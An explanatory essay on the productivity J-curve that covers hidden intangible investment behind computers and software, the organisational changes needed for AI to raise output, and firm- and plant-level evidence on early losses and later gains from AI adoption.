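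Firms can use some hidden assets to make others. For example, a company might use its own training programme to prepare the people who will train everyone else. The accounts then miss both an input and an output in the same year, and the errors partly cancel. But if building these assets takes up more and more of the workers and equipment that statisticians do count, the dip in measured productivity gets deeper.

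The absence of a dip isn't necessarily good news, because firms can avoid the costs of reorganising by doing little of it. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the model to listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US and found a large understatement of productivity only in the US. They suggest that firms in France and Japan did little reorganising. This explanation is consistent with the formula but hard to confirm from company valuations, since investors in different countries might value the same reorganisation differently.

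### When is a dip a real loss?

Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes the J-curve as "really an error in measuring total factor productivity". A dip in measured productivity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that firms have lost anything.

This conclusion assumes that hidden assets are worth what firms spent on them. If half of all AI projects ended with a procedure that nobody used, adding the full cost of that work back to output would hide a real loss. The model allows for bad luck in individual projects, but not for companies across the economy overestimating the value of what they are building.

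The model also does not clearly separate investment from disruption. Bounfour and colleagues explain that economists have traditionally treated the extra costs of installing capital, such as training and organisational change, as temporary outlays. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead treat them as part of the investment, and λ includes both the hidden assets and these adjustment costs.

An insurer might lose three weeks of work while installing a new system. If any competitor would have to lose the same three weeks to catch up, a system that is already running is worth more than its purchase price, and the J-curve model counts the lost weeks as investment. They would be a loss instead if a better-prepared firm could have avoided them, or if the system never worked.

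Reported TFP growth also overstates efficiency gains during the later surge. In the table of stages, it rises from 0.2 to 2.8 percent, which a reader would probably take as a sign that the technology had finally started to work. The output behind the higher figure is real, but part of it comes from assets that firms paid for years earlier and appears in the statistics as greater efficiency.

A J-curve can appear even when a technology does nothing for true TFP. If true growth were zero, the same investment figures would give measured growth of −1.8 percent in the boom and +0.81 percent afterwards. The formula can therefore only estimate how far measured growth is from true growth, given how much firms are investing and how large the multiplier is. It can't predict whether AI will make the economy more efficient.

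### Sowing and reaping

An older model produces a similar dip without any measurement error. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994) describes an economy in which new general-purpose technologies arrive one after another. Each one needs complementary inputs that nobody has developed yet, and has little effect on the economy until enough of them exist.

Growth therefore comes in cycles with two phases. In the sowing phase, people leave ordinary production to develop the new inputs, so output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. The reaping phase starts once enough compatible inputs exist for producers to benefit from the technology. Growth then picks up until another technology arrives and restarts the cycle.

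In both models, some people stop making goods for customers so that they can build something for later. If an accountant recorded the insurer's new procedure at its full value, they would find that TFP had never fallen. Better statistics would not remove the loss in Helpman and Trajtenberg's sowing phase, because the economy really is producing fewer goods than it could have, and the new inputs can't make up for that until there are enough of them.

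The insurer's procedure could end up in the same position if it works only when hospitals send their bills electronically, and most of them take another five years to start. Even if the procedure is good, the insurer has given up a year of its clerks' work and gets no benefit until the hospitals switch. One firm can't solve this problem by reorganising faster.

Helpman and Trajtenberg could not use algebra alone to get general results about how the cycles vary, so they simulated the model under a wide range of assumptions and analysed the results statistically. The simulations show that such cycles are possible, but not that any past slowdown was one. They suggested electrification, and perhaps computers, as possible examples.

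The history of electric power gives them some support, since a shortage of lathes built for individual motors helped delay unit drive. But the gains in North Carolina's cotton mills suggest that factories could benefit before every complementary input was ready.

The original model assumes the whole economy switches to the new technology at once. In a 1996 follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg let industries adopt it at different times. Each new group of adopters sets off another slow phase and then a fast one, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. If software companies reorganised around AI first, then banks and then hospitals, the economy could go through several dips before a long expansion.

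## How much hidden investment did computers and software require?

Computers are the best available test of the J-curve model because firms had been buying them for decades when economists applied it. After adjusting for the large uncounted investment the model implies, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity (TFP) was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed. The estimate does not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004, and it relies on share prices, which can be high for reasons other than hidden investment.

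### The gains arrived, then faded

US output per hour grew only 1.1 percent in 1995, eight years after Solow's remark. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, growth then rose to 3.1 percent in 1998 and 4.3 percent in 2002, and averaged 3.3 percent a year from 1998 to 2005. This faster growth seemed to support David's prediction that the gains were still to come.

The revival ended before the financial crisis. Growth was back down to 1.1 percent in 2006, so the crisis can't have started the slowdown. Growth jumped in 2009 and 2010, around the recession, but otherwise stayed low and did not exceed 1.4 percent in any year from 2011 to 2018. Syverson, using more recent data, puts the average for the 2010s at about 1.5 percent, roughly half the rate during the boom.

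David thought the gains had taken so long partly because personal computers left the organisation of work unchanged. They sped up many different tasks, such as typing letters and adding up figures, but firms mostly fitted them into existing jobs, much as the Taftville mill had attached an electric motor to its old shafts. David expected more from equipment built for a particular job, such as hand-held scanners for tracking stock, and from networks that let firms change how departments worked together.

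David thought enthusiasts had missed this because of "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness. They saw the distant benefits clearly but not the obstacles just ahead.

### Computers paid more in firms that reorganised

In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) describe a medical products manufacturer they call MacroMed. It bought flexible, computer-controlled machines to make a wider range of products, but its workers ran them like the old ones. One worker still believed in stopping the machines for product changes as rarely as possible. That had been good advice for the old equipment, but it wasted the flexibility the firm had just paid for.

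Managers eventually installed the machines at a new site, with young workers who had never learned the old habits. Productivity rose so much that the managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked for the same pattern in about 400 large US firms. They asked managers how much authority teams had and how the firm trained and selected its workers, then compared the answers with data on each firm's computers and output. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002) recall in *Intangible Assets* that firms that combined computers with certain ways of organising work were significantly more productive in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

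In a 1998 article, Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that firms with both computers and decentralised work practices were about 5 percent more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could do worse than firms that did neither.

Well-run firms might be better at both buying computers and organising work. The survey also covered work practices only once, in 1995 and 1996, so it could not show whether firms became more productive after they reorganised.

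Changes over time provide better evidence. Brynjolfsson and Hitt followed more than 600 firms from 1987 to 1994 and compared growth in their computer stock with growth in their productivity. Over one year, the measured benefits of computers were about equal to their costs. Over periods of up to seven years, the benefits were two to eight times as large, depending on the statistical method. Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggest that the short-run figure captures the direct effect of the computers, while the long-run figure also includes the effect of reorganising around them.

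Part of that increase could be a statistical artefact, because random errors in counting a firm's computers distort one-year changes more than seven-year changes. If the increase is real, firms had to wait for most of the benefit. On average they did not go through a clear dip first, because computers roughly covered their measured costs in the short run.

### Estimating hidden assets from share prices

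A firm's bills give some idea of how much it spends on reorganisation. In the late 1990s, a typical firm spent $20.5 million to install an enterprise resource planning system, which manages things like orders, stock and accounts in one place. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that hardware made up less than 4 percent of the cost and software about 16 percent. The rest included the cost of designing new procedures and training workers.

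Other spending comes to about four dollars for every dollar of hardware and software, so the intangible multiplier would be around 5. The true figure would be higher because these costs leave out the time of the firm's existing employees, including its top managers.

Nobody has records of this hidden investment for the whole economy, so economists estimate it from companies' stock market values. Suppose two companies appear identical except that one owns an extra $1 million of computers. If investors value that company at $12 million more, they must think it has something else worth $11 million, such as trained staff and procedures that make good use of the computers.

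No two companies are identical, so researchers use a regression, which estimates how market value varies with each kind of asset while holding the others constant. Hitt and colleagues found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with up to $11.80 of market value. Buying a dollar's worth of computers could not by itself add $11.80 to a company's value, because every firm would then keep buying computers until the gain disappeared. They argue that the extra value is roughly what it costs to make the computers useful.

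An earlier version of the study found that companies with both more computers and the new work practices had disproportionately high market values. This supports the hidden-investment explanation, because investors would have little reason to pay extra for the combination if only the computers were valuable.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about $4 and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $4 to $20. The earlier version put the value at just over $5, while Brynjolfsson and Yang (1999) got about $10 from 820 non-financial firms. Two later studies found values close to $12, although one measured engineers' pay rather than computers. Brynjolfsson or one of his J-curve co-authors worked on each of these studies, so they are not fully independent.

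For research and development, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the multiplier themselves, using US listed companies from 1962 to 2017. Their basic equation was:

market value = constant + a × total assets + b × accumulated research spending

The multiplier b is the number of dollars of market value associated with each dollar of research. It was between 2.4 and 3.0 in the 2018 draft and between 2.2 and 2.8 in the revised version. Including accumulated spending on sales and administration, some of which may also have built hidden assets, lowered it to between 1.5 and 2.0.

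The number a was very close to 1 in every case, so investors valued a dollar of ordinary assets at about a dollar, as we would expect if share prices were accurate and these assets needed little hidden investment.

### Results for research, hardware and software

Because investment in research has been so steady, correcting for it lowers the level of TFP at the end of 2017 by only 1.6 percent.

Hardware and software matter more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no company-level data on either, so they used a multiplier of 10 for both, a little below the estimate for computers. On this assumption, hidden investment that went with hardware left official TFP 3.2 percent too low by the end of 2016, and hidden investment that went with software left it 12.4 percent too low.

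Computer hardware and software are at different points on the J-curve. Hardware investment has slowed, so by the end of the period official figures were overstating TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, and the gap in the level of TFP had stopped widening. Software investment was still growing quickly, and official figures were understating TFP growth by about 0.3 points a year in 2016, down from about 1.25 points in the late 1990s.

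Counting the training, procedures and other assets that firms built alongside their hardware and software puts total factor productivity (TFP), the output from a given amount of measured labour and capital, 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. Those assets were worth trillions of dollars.

### Why this does not explain the slowdown

If TFP had kept growing after 2004 at its 1995–2004 rate, US output would have been about $3.5 trillion higher by the end of 2017, or 17.4 percent. That is close to the 15.9 percent correction, so it is tempting to conclude that the missing output was hidden investment all along. But most of the gap between official and corrected TFP had already opened by 2004:

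| | Official figures | Corrected, 2018 draft | Corrected, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth per year, 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.53% | 2.20% |
| TFP growth per year, 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.85% | 0.71% |
| Slowdown | 1.23 points | 1.68 points | 1.49 points |
| TFP level above official, end of 2004 | – | 15.9% | 11.3% |
| TFP level above official, end of 2017 | – | 22% | 15.9% |

(The figure 15.9 percent appears twice by coincidence, for different years.) In both versions, the correction raises growth in both periods, but more in the first, so the slowdown becomes larger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that hidden assets can greatly affect the level of productivity without explaining a change in its growth.

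They also note that the result would change if each dollar of measured investment came with more hidden investment after 2004 than before. But to bring corrected growth in 2005–2017 back up to 2.20 percent, the correction would have to average 1.80 points a year instead of 0.31, almost six times as much.

Hidden investment in AI was probably too small to explain the slowdown in GDP growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that it would have needed to reach $107 billion in 2017 to account for the 0.55-point fall in growth between 2000–2007 and 2010–2017. Companies' measured spending on AI was $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016, so hidden investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times as large. That ratio is plausible given the estimates for computers, but AI spending had been several times smaller a few years earlier, when growth was already slow. The calculation is generous even for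 2017, because hidden investment would have had to rise by $107 billion that year, not just reach that amount, to take 0.55 points off growth.

The corrected figures also do little to explain the paradox that Solow described. The table implies that official TFP was only about 5 percent too low at the end of 1994. An error of that size, spread over the years since the late 1960s, would have lowered measured TFP growth by less than 0.2 percentage points a year, whereas David's figures show growth falling by about 1.4 points after 1966.

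The timing also fits poorly with the J-curve as an explanation of the 1995–2004 boom. In the model, measured growth picks up late because hidden assets start to raise output while investment slows. But official figures understated growth most in the late 1990s, so productivity boomed despite the measurement error. The boom was a real improvement in TFP, though it may still have come from reorganisation that firms had started earlier, as the studies of individual companies suggest.

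### Can share prices measure hidden assets?

All these corrections assume that a company's extra market value comes from assets it has built. But investors also pay more for companies that face little competition and can charge high prices. If those companies own a lot of computers, the regression will count the value of their market power as investment in training and new procedures, and the corrected figures will include output that nobody produced.

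Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2019), in *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital*, estimate that intangible capital related to information technology made up about 25 percent of firms' total assets by 2016, and that a small group of "superstar" firms owned a disproportionate share. A high share price at one of these firms could reflect better systems than its competitors have built, or it could reflect pricing power.

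Investors can also be too optimistic. The economist Robert Hall (2000) argued that high share prices were a serious measure of the resources companies owned, though he acknowledged that sceptics thought they were an irrational bubble. By October 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had lost more than three-quarters of its value. According to the technology commentator Wladawsky-Berger (2021), the market value of companies' digital capital rose sharply in the boom and fell in the bust. Companies' procedures and trained staff are unlikely to have disappeared that quickly, so at least one of those valuations was probably wrong.

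Using the same multiplier every year keeps such swings out of the results for hardware and software, but the results then can't show whether hidden investment per dollar changed. If the multiplier had followed share prices, the correction would probably have been larger during the dot-com boom, and the slowdown afterwards would have looked even worse.

Tambe and colleagues found that companies using AI had high market values before they had higher revenue or productivity. They interpret this as a sign that investors expect hidden assets to pay off later. Misplaced optimism among investors would produce the same pattern, so the two explanations can't be distinguished until the returns arrive or fail to.

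Cummins (2005), in *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital*, tried to allow for errors in share prices and for lasting differences between companies. He concluded that methods that ignore these problems produce estimates that are too high. He still found that organisational capital linked to information technology returned about 70 percent a year, which is hard to explain unless firms face large costs that the accounts leave out. He found no such excess return for research or advertising. The evidence that computers required hidden investment therefore doesn't rest entirely on share prices being accurate, although estimates of the size of that investment do.

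Software is the most doubtful part of the total, because it supplies most of the correction and its multiplier is based on the one for computers. In the 1990s, companies rarely recorded software they had developed themselves as an asset, so some of the $12 of market value per dollar of computers may have been the value of the software running on them. Applying a multiplier of 10 to both hardware and software could therefore count some of the same assets twice. A multiplier of 5, close to what the installation costs suggest, would reduce the software correction from 12.4 percent to roughly 5.5 percent, and a multiplier of 2 would reduce it to less than 1.5 percent.

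## What must firms change before AI pays off?

Computers paid off best in firms that also reorganised their work, and AI requires much of the same complementary investment. People can use AI immediately to write or code faster, and recent experiments show that this alone often raises their output. Larger gains usually require a company to change how colleagues check, share and hand over work, which takes longer.

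### A ten-hour job

Suppose a job takes ten hours: four to draft a document and six to review it and hand it over. If AI halves the drafting time and nothing else changes, the job takes eight hours. If the company also redesigns the process so that review and hand-over take half as long, the job takes five.

| | Drafting | Review and hand-over | Total | Jobs per 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old routine | 4 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours | 40 |
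| AI added to the old routine | 2 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 50 |
| AI and a redesigned routine | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 80 |

Adding AI to the old routine raises output per hour by 25 percent, while adding AI and redesigning the routine doubles it. A better drafting tool can't close that gap, because even if drafting took no time, the other six hours of work would remain and output per hour would rise by only two-thirds.

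The 25 percent isn't automatic either. A team of ten, each working 40 hours a week, might have four people drafting and six reviewing, and finish 40 jobs a week. Once AI halves the drafting time, the four drafters can produce 80 drafts a week, but the six reviewers can still review only 40. Every drafter can truthfully report working twice as fast, but the team's finished output doesn't rise until some of the drafters start reviewing.

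A company that uses AI to speed up drafting but leaves the rest of its workflow unchanged is like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old line shafts. Redesigning the workflow would mean changing who checks what, in which order, or whether some work needs a second person. Some of these changes would pay off without AI. If a team saves five hours, but could have saved three of them without AI by halving its review time, only the other two hours are attributable to AI.

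In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. A randomised trial of 105,934 women compared this routine with AI-supported screening. The AI group needed 61,248 readings instead of 109,692, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review by the economist Alex Imas. That is little more than one reading per woman instead of two. Radiologists in the AI group also found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, and the false alarm rate did not rise. A clinic that used AI to speed up each reading but still required two radiologists per scan would not have reduced the number of readings.

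### What else do firms have to pay for?

AI needs usable data and written context. Anthropic (2025) compared how much text business customers gave its Claude models for different tasks with how much Claude wrote in return. Each 1 percent of extra input went with only 0.38 percent more output. On that pattern, doubling the output would take about six times as much input. Anthropic concludes that access to information may limit complex uses more than the models' ability does. In software, *Knowledge Activation* (2026) notes that an AI agent starting work at a company lacks information such as naming conventions, limits on how to release code, and compliance rules.

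The AI also has to work with the company's existing software. If it can't open the claims database, a clerk has to copy text between two windows. Surveys cited in *Position: Avoid Overstretching LLMs for Every Enterprise Task* (2026) identify old systems and data-handling rules as major obstacles, and find that most companies have not moved beyond pilots and isolated uses.

Managers must decide which AI output needs human approval, who gives it and who answers for mistakes. Staff also need training. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people who studied a technical subject with AI did better on average than those who used traditional materials, but the gains varied widely. Skill at getting useful answers from the AI and checking them predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not.

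A study of more than 12,000 European firms, which Imas also reviews, found that each additional percentage point of spending on training added 5.9 points to the productivity gain from AI, while the same increase in spending on software and data added 2.4 points. The training figure is hard to take literally because it is larger than the average gain from adopting AI, about 4 percent. Firms that spend more on training are probably also better run in other ways.

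Firms may also have to change how they divide work. In the study *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. To save money this way, the company would have to assign some projects to one person instead of two and give the second person other work.

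Finally, some of the gains come from new products. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI startups had 25 percent fewer staff, with smaller shares of managers and entry-level workers, but investors valued them about as highly. One main reason was that they built AI into what they sold instead of only using it in their own work. They also had no old routines to redesign, so they are a poor guide to how quickly an established insurer could do the same.

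Companies record most of this spending as an expense, so they deduct it from the year's profit and show no asset for it. The table gives the usual treatment under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which listed companies in most countries outside the US follow.

| Investment | Usual treatment in company accounts |
|---|---|
| Training | Expense |
| Reorganising departments and jobs | Expense |
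| Setting up software that runs on a supplier's cloud | Often an expense, though extra code the customer controls may count as an asset |
| New procedures, including for checking and sign-off | Expense until the project passes strict tests |
| Writing down know-how and organising data | Mostly expense, unless it creates a separate asset that passes the tests |
| New products | Research and launch costs are expenses; later development can count as an asset |

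To pass the tests, a firm must show, among other things, that the project will work, that it will probably bring in benefits and that its cost can be measured. In the standard's example, a firm spends 1,000 in a year on a new production process but meets the tests only from 1 December. It records the 900 it spent before that date as an expense and the remaining 100 as an asset.

National accounts follow separate rules, which are starting to change. The 2025 international standard recommends counting as investment the data that organisations collect for their own use. Experimental US estimates in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* suggest that this would have raised economic growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2024, but slightly lowered TFP growth, because the extra capital outweighed the extra output. Leaving out this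 one asset therefore made official figures overstate TFP growth, as happens in the later part of the J-curve.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got merged per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, through 196,212 pull requests. Conditions were unusually good, since the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

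It reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, 2.09 times as many. The researchers also compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. By this measure, AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The full effect could be anywhere between the two figures, because better models and automated reviewers may have helped people who were not using AI tools.

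The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase in output did not come simply from engineers splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Output rose 44 percent in codebases started since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, where the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no gain.

Code review became the constraint. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. AI-written code that people reviewed took about 20 percent longer than other code to get from the first review to merging.

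The company kept up by shifting work from human to automated reviewers rather than by reviewing faster, and changes took longer overall to go from first draft to merge. The redesign's success depends partly on whether the automated reviewers catch what people used to catch, which the number of merged pull requests does not show. Early signs are fairly good. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written code was not followed by unusually many bug fixes. These measures would miss problems that take years to appear, such as code that nobody in the company understands.

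### Are other companies reorganising?

AI use is spreading faster than evidence that firms are reorganising. A study of S&P 500 companies, cited in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), found that only 11 percent had deeply integrated AI into their business processes.

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, examined ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to large organisations. Its text output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that already had it in June. In a sample of 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages, people used it in every kind of department and at every seniority level. Writing, technical work and drafting messages made up much of this use. OpenAI employed or paid all the researchers, and they had no data on productivity or on whether routines had changed.

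Data on listed US companies give some support to the idea that AI needs complements. Companies that had spent more on research and administration by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were more likely to buy its enterprise version later. The link with administrative spending weakens when technology and research-heavy industries are excluded, and could then be due to chance.

Job adverts offer a more direct clue about how companies expect to organise work. *Skill Deprioritization* covers 1,820 listed US companies in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It compares companies in industries where AI could do more of the work with those in less exposed industries. Adverts asking for skills in dividing up and scheduling work fell 23 percent at the more exposed companies, relative to the others. Demand for coordination skills fell 21 percent, and demand for skills in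 monitoring staff fell by about as much. Demand for skills in staffing, designing incentives or resolving conflicts showed no statistically significant change.

Companies' demand for conflict resolvers may also have fallen. The estimated fall was about 20 percent, close to the one for coordination, but less precise. A hiring slump in the more exposed industries could explain part of the pattern. A company can also stop advertising for coordinators long before it has found another way to coordinate, so the adverts are better evidence of what managers expected than of what they had changed.

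### Why is redesign slow?

Much of the knowledge a company would have to write down is tacit, meaning that people use it but have never had to explain it. An experienced claims clerk may know which hospitals send confusing bills without being able to say how they can tell. New employees pick this up over weeks or months by making mistakes and asking colleagues. For an AI system to use it, somebody has to notice the rule, write it down and keep it up to date, although AI may be able to do part of this itself.

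Departments also have to change together, because workers can change how they answer email on their own but need everyone's agreement to cancel a weekly meeting. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Those who used it in more than half the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31 percent cut. Their time in meetings did not change significantly, even though they used Copilot most in meetings.

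The typical worker in that trial had only one close colleague with Copilot, which might explain why meetings stayed the same, but results were similar for workers who had more. Small groups of users apparently weren't enough to change shared habits, at least within six months.

Managers often can't see the gain in advance. A customer service chatbot is a more obvious idea than rearranging the whole path from an order to a payment. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning (2026) tested how much this matters with 515 fast-growing startups. All of them got AI models, credits for using them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*).

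The startups that studied the examples found 44 percent more uses for AI than the other group and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. This is the best evidence that redesign adds something beyond access and technical skill, because both groups had those. The revenue figure warrants some caution because the gains came mostly from the top tenth of firms and the programme lasted only ten weeks. Startups also have few old habits and no rival departments, so a large company might learn the same lessons and still struggle to act on them.

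Staff may also resist, sometimes with good reason. A coordinator who explains their job in enough detail for an AI system to do it may be helping to eliminate it. Direct evidence on resistance is thin. At the software company, 113 of the 564 developers that He and colleagues analysed never used the main AI tools, although the tools were free and the target applied to everyone. Some of the 113 may have left before most colleagues started using the tools, so we can't assume they all objected. He and colleagues also cite interviews suggesting that pressure to produce more can backfire when workers get no time to learn the tools.

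### The case that AI pays off without redesign

Many experiments have found gains soon after workers got access to AI, even though their firms had not reorganised. In a study of 5,172 customer support agents, published in 2025 and reviewed by Imas, an AI assistant raised issues resolved per hour by about 15 percent, and by 30 to 35 percent for less experienced agents. Three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 software developers found a 26 percent increase in completed pull requests.

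Studies of online retail have found similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI support for customer service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba shortened chats and raised customers' ratings. For *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), Fang, Yuan and colleagues ran experiments with millions of users and products on an international shopping site. AI increased sales in most of the uses they tried, by as much as 16.3 percent, but had no detectable effect in some.

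Even the software company's wait seems to have been shorter than ten months. Three months after developers started using AI, their output already averaged 1.32 times its previous level, compared with 1.41 times after nine months. He et al. stress that gains grew with accumulated use, but productive developers also tend to use the tools more, so this pattern may be weak evidence of how long learning takes.

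Gains can come quickly when AI speeds up the task that takes up most of a job. If drafting took nine of the hours in the ten-hour example, halving drafting time would cut the job to five and a half hours without any redesign. Support agents are close to this case because they usually finish a conversation alone. Their employers had also already made some of the complementary investments, such as keeping records of conversations and measuring how many problems each agent solved.

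Faster work is not always more valuable. Alibaba's customers made repeat queries as often as before. In the developer trials, the share of successful software builds fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra output may have been trial and error.

Access to AI alone can also fail to help. Experienced programmers working on large, familiar projects took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, though the study had only 16 participants and the tools have improved greatly since. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a trial in which 640 small business owners in Kenya received either an AI adviser or a standard business guide. The adviser had no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well appeared to gain about 15 percent from it, while weaker ones did 8 to 10 percent worse.

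## Do firms that adopt AI lose productivity before they gain it?

Some firms do lose productivity first, but the best evidence comes from factories that adopted AI before ChatGPT existed. US manufacturers that used more AI in 2017 had lost about 2 percent of their productivity since 2012, and older firms accounted for most of the loss. Studies that include newer AI mostly find gains or no effect. One study of US banks reports a large loss, but its evidence is weak.

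A factory loses real output when a new system keeps stopping the line, whereas the loss in the J-curve model is an accounting error. Only data on whole firms or plants can show whether such real losses outweigh the gains, because a trial of one task would miss stoppages elsewhere in the plant.

### US factories before ChatGPT

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on two datasets. One is a compulsory survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021. The average plant was 29 years old and had about 170 workers. The other covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The researchers compared these firms' results in 2012 and 2017, then followed their growth to 2021.

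The 2021 survey defined AI as a system that learns about its environment and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Examples include cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will need repair. About 23 percent of plants used any AI. The researchers turned each plant's answers into an index of AI use and report results for a one-standard-deviation increase in the index, a typical difference between plants.

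AI systems can reduce output at first. An algorithm that learns the best settings for a production line has to try some that are worse than the current ones. Managers who don't yet trust it may also keep the old line running as a backup.

### How large was the early loss?

Plants that use AI tend to be large, and large plants produce more anyway. McElheran and colleagues therefore tried three ways to separate the effect of AI from existing differences between plants that adopt it and plants that don't.

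First, they compared plants that were alike in size, industry, age, management practices, workers' education and use of other digital tools. Plants with more AI had about the same output per worker, but they needed more equipment to produce it, so their TFP was 1.3 percent lower. This comparison can't adjust for anything the survey didn't ask about.

Second, they compared each firm with itself. They assumed that almost no firm used AI in 2012 and measured the change in productivity by 2017. Firms with more AI had lost about 2 percent. As in the study of cotton mills, this method removes the effect of permanent differences between firms, but not of other changes over the same five years. A firm that was losing customers might have turned to AI for help, and the estimate would then wrongly attribute to AI the drop in productivity caused by losing customers.

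The third method gives a far larger TFP loss of 44 percent. The survey asked plant managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and 12 percent named a lack of expertise. The other plants scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their output per worker was about 6 percent lower. If a lack of expertise affects productivity only by limiting the use of AI, that difference in AI use must have caused the whole 6 percent gap. A standard deviation is about twelve times as large, so it would cut output per worker by about 54 percent. The same calculation for TFP gives the 44 percent loss.

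This figure describes the roughly 3 percent of plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise, and McElheran and colleagues don't think it applies to most plants. The plants in that 3 percent were less digitised than average and less likely to share a site with their firm's headquarters, so they probably had less data and less support.

The figure may be too large even for them, because the method multiplies any other difference between the two groups by twelve. A manager who has looked seriously at AI is more likely to notice a lack of expertise than one who sees no use for it. If managers who look into new technology also run better plants, their advantage would appear in the comparison as a loss caused by AI. A 1 percent advantage would produce a false loss of about 11 percent.

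The researchers tested for this problem in workshops that make small custom orders and in single-plant firms, two groups where expertise made no difference to AI use. If expertise affected productivity only through AI, it should make no difference to productivity in these groups, and they found no clear difference. But the margins of error were wide enough to include the 6 percent gap found in the full sample, so the test is weak evidence against the problem.

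The Census Bureau's edition of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* reported "causal evidence" of a J-curve. In the December 2025 draft, McElheran and colleagues more cautiously call the third method one part of "a collage of evidence". A loss of 1 or 2 percent is the more believable estimate for a typical manufacturer, though part of that loss could reflect which firms chose AI rather than the effect of AI itself.

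### Old firms lose and young firms gain

The average combines very different effects for younger and older firms. The table shows the effects implied by the study's estimates for firms of four ages, assuming the effect of AI changes smoothly with age. Each figure is for one standard deviation more AI use.

| Age of firm | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
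|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | about 0 | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | about 0 |

Few of these firms follow a clear J-curve. The youngest gain productivity from the start, while the oldest lose productivity and then grow no faster than similar firms without AI. A 25-year-old firm, about the average age in the sample, loses productivity and then improves, but recovers only a small part of the loss over four years.

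The average for firms of all ages is similar. Firms with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had 0.3 percent more growth in sales per worker over the next four years, 0.5 percent more in sales and 0.8 percent more in employment. These figures cover only firms that survived until 2021. If AI helped put some firms out of business, the true recovery was weaker. McElheran and colleagues also don't know exactly when each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the low point lasted.

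Firms trying to expand into new markets lost less productivity after adopting AI than other firms did, perhaps because they could spread the cost over growing sales. Plants that make a few products in a continuous flow also seemed to lose less, which makes sense because steady production is easier to predict.

Old plants may have lost more because AI disrupted routines that had worked well. Many US factories use methods inspired by Toyota, in which workers on the line know the production targets, regularly review the results and report problems. When old plants adopted AI, they appear to have dropped some of these practices, especially those involving ordinary workers. The researchers calculate that this explains about half of the productivity loss at plants more than 25 years old.

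That would be a real loss, and correcting the accounts would make it look worse, because these plants were losing uncounted assets. In the J-curve model, firms build such assets during the dip.

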